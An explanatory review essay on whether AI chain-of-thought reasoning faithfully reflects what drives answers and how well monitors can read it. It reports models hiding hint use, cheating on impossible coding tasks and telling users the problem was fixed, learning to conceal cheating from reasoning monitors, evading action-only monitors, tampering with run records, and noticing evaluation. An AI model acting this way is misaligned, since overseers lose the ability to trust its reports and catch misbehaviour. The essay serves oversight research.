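Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs that contained one, or about 29%. The share of the cases where a hint changed its answer in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The abstract reports the 89.9% figure, but an unweighted average in the appendix gives 74.6% for the same model.

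Training method and model family predicted a model's score better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) or to someone's opinion (53.9%), although Young had expected the lowest rates for hints hidden in metadata or grading code. The kind of influence seems to matter in other experiments too. Young cites Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to R1 and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

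Deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint takes judgement. Young applied three automated scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the resulting faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that appealed to someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. The choice of scoring method can't explain the whole gap between the best and worst models, but it may explain a difference of five or ten points between two models.

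A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young infers that models recognise the hint's influence internally and systematically suppress it in their output. That inference is too strong, because the search also counts reasoning that mentions the professor only to dismiss the professor's opinion, and a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whether or not it concerns the hint. The gap still matters because people who see only the final answer will miss most of the influences that the reasoning text mentions.

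### Cases without a planted hint

Chen and colleagues call their scenarios somewhat contrived, since ordinary questions don't include the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for similar failures on ordinary prompts. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This suggests some inclination towards "yes" that neither argument mentions.

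Barez and colleagues describe two more kinds of case from the same research. In the first, a model corrects an error without acknowledging it in writing. For example, it gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses 13 when adding it to the other sides. In the second, a model working on a problem from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition, takes a logically invalid step and still reaches the right answer. In both cases, someone who followed the written steps literally would not reach the model's answer, so part of the computation must have happened outside the text.

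A hint can also affect the steps themselves. The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 also gave it a problem in which it had to multiply a cosine by 5. The user suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku could not calculate the cosine, but it wrote that the value was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. The researchers traced the influences between its internal features and found that the 0.8 came from the user's 4. Haiku had worked backwards to find a value that would lead to the suggested answer, but its text presents that value as a reason for the answer. This is more misleading than leaving out a hint, although, like the addition example, it is a finding about a single prompt.

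### Whether the text explains the answer

Barez and colleagues conclude from such cases that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. They consider a chain faithful only if its steps are sound, its conclusion causally depends on them, and the text discloses all relevant causes. In their example, a model is given a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm and the false hint that these lengths sum to 32. The model might work through Pythagoras' theorem correctly, copy 32 into its last line and never mention the hint. Every step but the last would be sound, but the text would omit the actual source of the answer.

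Barez and colleagues are mainly worried about misplaced trust. Suppose the vision system of a self-driving car registers a cyclist but classifies it as a road sign, and the written reasoning describes the road ahead as clear. Engineers who rely on that text will look for the wrong fault. They examined 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought and estimate that 244 of them treat it as a way of interpreting the model. The share was 16 of 42 for medical papers and 17 of 27 for papers on autonomous systems. Barez and colleagues recommend checking the text against the model's internals, for example by activation patching, before anyone relies on it as an explanation.

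Their first condition is hard to defend as part of faithfulness. If a model writes 3 × 8 = 22 and then uses the 22, the step is wrong, but it accurately shows where the wrong answer came from, which is what someone trying to fix the model would want to know. The second condition is hard to test because models can often recompute a missing step, as in the deletion experiments.

Most of the dispute concerns the third condition. Leaving out one cause is different from misdescribing a computation. A student who glimpses the answer to an exam question and then works it out properly has written a true account of the calculation, even if the glimpse determined which method the student tried. A chain that omits a hint may likewise describe steps the model did carry out. This argument doesn't cover all the evidence, because Chen and colleagues found that models often invented reasons why a wrong option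 was right, and Haiku based its cosine value only on the answer that value was supposed to support.

A stronger reply is that the questions in the hint tests were not hard enough to require a chain of thought. Chen and colleagues point out this limitation and say that a model might be unable to avoid mentioning its real reasoning on harder tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this question in August 2025 and found that the written reasoning was informative when the hint was hard to use. The argument from serial depth predicts this result, since a model can copy an answer letter in one pass but may need written steps to decode one.

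Others judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict the model's answers to related questions. Mayne and colleagues found in 2026 that models' explanations of their own answers do help. The explanations must therefore contain some information about what the model responds to, even if they are incomplete.

These results are compatible if some causes of an answer need more serial computation than others. A hint, a bias towards "yes" or a preference for what the user wants can change an answer within a single forward pass, so the model doesn't have to write about it. The text is more informative about calculations and plans that the model could not complete without writing. The argument by Barez and colleagues is therefore strongest in medicine and law, where the main worry is an unstated bias, and weaker where the worry is a long plan.

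### What the text adds for a monitor

Developers increasingly use one model to monitor another. The monitor has to detect particular things, such as whether an agent cheated on a task, and doesn't need a complete explanation to do so. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, therefore measures how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of an agent's behaviour, rather than how faithful the agent's reasoning is. The result depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, a monitor that can't read French can't monitor an agent that reasons in French, even if the reasoning is faithful.

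Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, built three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, they change something in the agent's input and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the behaviour. This extends the hint test. They tell the monitor that the agent received the change even when it did not, so the monitor can judge only by the agent's output.
- In a process test, they use problems that have only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem. When the agent gets the right answer, they check whether the monitor can find one of those solutions in the text.
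- In an outcome test, the result itself reveals the behaviour. If an agent passes all the checks on a programming task that is impossible, it must have cheated, and the question is whether the monitor can find evidence of that decision.

On one impossible task, an agent wrote in its reasoning that the approach it was considering was "arguably cheating". Another agent did the same kind of thing without mentioning it, then told the user that it had fixed the problem.

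They score a monitor by

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of real cases that it flags and TNR is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Guan and colleagues chose this measure because agents misbehave at different rates, and the more common F1 score changes with that rate. Take a monitor that is right about 99% of bad cases and 99% of harmless ones. If half the cases are bad, its F1 is 0.99. If one in a thousand is bad, its F1 drops to about 0.17, although the monitor is just as good at telling them apart. The new measure stays at 0.98 in both situations. It makes agents comparable, but it also hides a practical difficulty, since in the second situation about ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

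Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the agent's actions and final answers, at every level of reasoning effort. Monitors that saw everything did best. The chain of thought therefore contains information that behaviour alone does not reveal. Monitors often missed what they were meant to detect when they had only actions or short chains. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor, and letting the monitor reason longer helped more when it could read the agent's reasoning.

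An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, found this advantage for programming agents in March 2025. GPT-4o could detect cheating by reading the reasoning of an o3-mini agent, even though GPT-4o was the weaker model. Cheating on a programming task usually takes many steps, because the agent has to work out how the checks operate and write code to satisfy them. Following a hint takes almost no steps, which may explain why models in the hint experiments usually did not mention what had influenced them.

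Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model with more reasoning effort could often match a larger model with less, and that its text was easier to monitor. The smaller model then costs more to run, and they call this extra cost a "monitorability tax". In preliminary tests, asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor its further reasoning also helped substantially.

### How training changes the text

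Chen and colleagues expected that training a model to rely more on its chain of thought would also make it mention hints more often. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only correct answers. The rate at which the model acknowledged hints initially rose by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off at 28% and 20% despite much more training. One would expect this if mathematics training teaches a model to write down the calculations it needs, since following a hint doesn't require such a calculation.

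In a second experiment, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. For example, if a hint pointed to fish as the answer to a question about what increases the risk of cancer, a model might argue at length for fish without mentioning the hint. The reward did not depend on the written reasoning, so training neither penalized the models for mentioning the hint nor required them to.

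Developers can also apply a reward to the text itself. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's researchers penalised agents whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in their reasoning. Light training of this kind made the agents more capable and better behaved, but after heavier training they went on cheating and their reasoning stopped showing it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the same effect in a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the model's reasoning text could influence the reward. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so a monitor that relied on such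 mentions would have missed more than a third of cases by the end.

A model might stop mentioning cheating because cheating has become routine. To rule this out, Google looked at a comparable run in which the reward could not depend on the reasoning. The model in that run mentioned cheating at roughly the same rate throughout, so pressure on the text probably caused the drop in the other run. Two small runs can't establish how large the effect would be in a commercial model, but its direction was the same as in OpenAI's experiment.

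In its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommended that, all else being equal, developers should avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", and that they should publish tests of how monitorable their models are. The same year, Anwar and colleagues instead explored rewarding models for informative reasoning text. Such a reward encourages disclosure, but it still trains the model on how its text appears to a reader, so developers who used it would need to check the result with a test not used in the reward.

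### The decline in 2026

Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the models they studied, and they saw no particular reason to worry about the trends. That now looks optimistic, because Taylor and colleagues reported that monitorability has weakened in later models. It has weakened partly because models do more reasoning without writing it down, and partly because they have more control over what they write.

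The UK AI Security Institute measured that control by telling models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave things out unprompted, and the institute gave no figures for that. Models may also have had this ability for longer than the measurements indicate. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a newer test of this kind than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

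Some models also respond to being watched. In 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present. A model's reasoning when it expects a reader may therefore be a poor guide to how it reasons otherwise.

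Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported the same of Astra. The institute also found that recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions, so ignoring the written reasoning would not solve the problem. Astra's reasoning has remained useful in some serious cases. When OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the records of their own runs, what they were doing was still visible in their reasoning, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully falsified its reasoning. The institute expects monitoring to work best where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.
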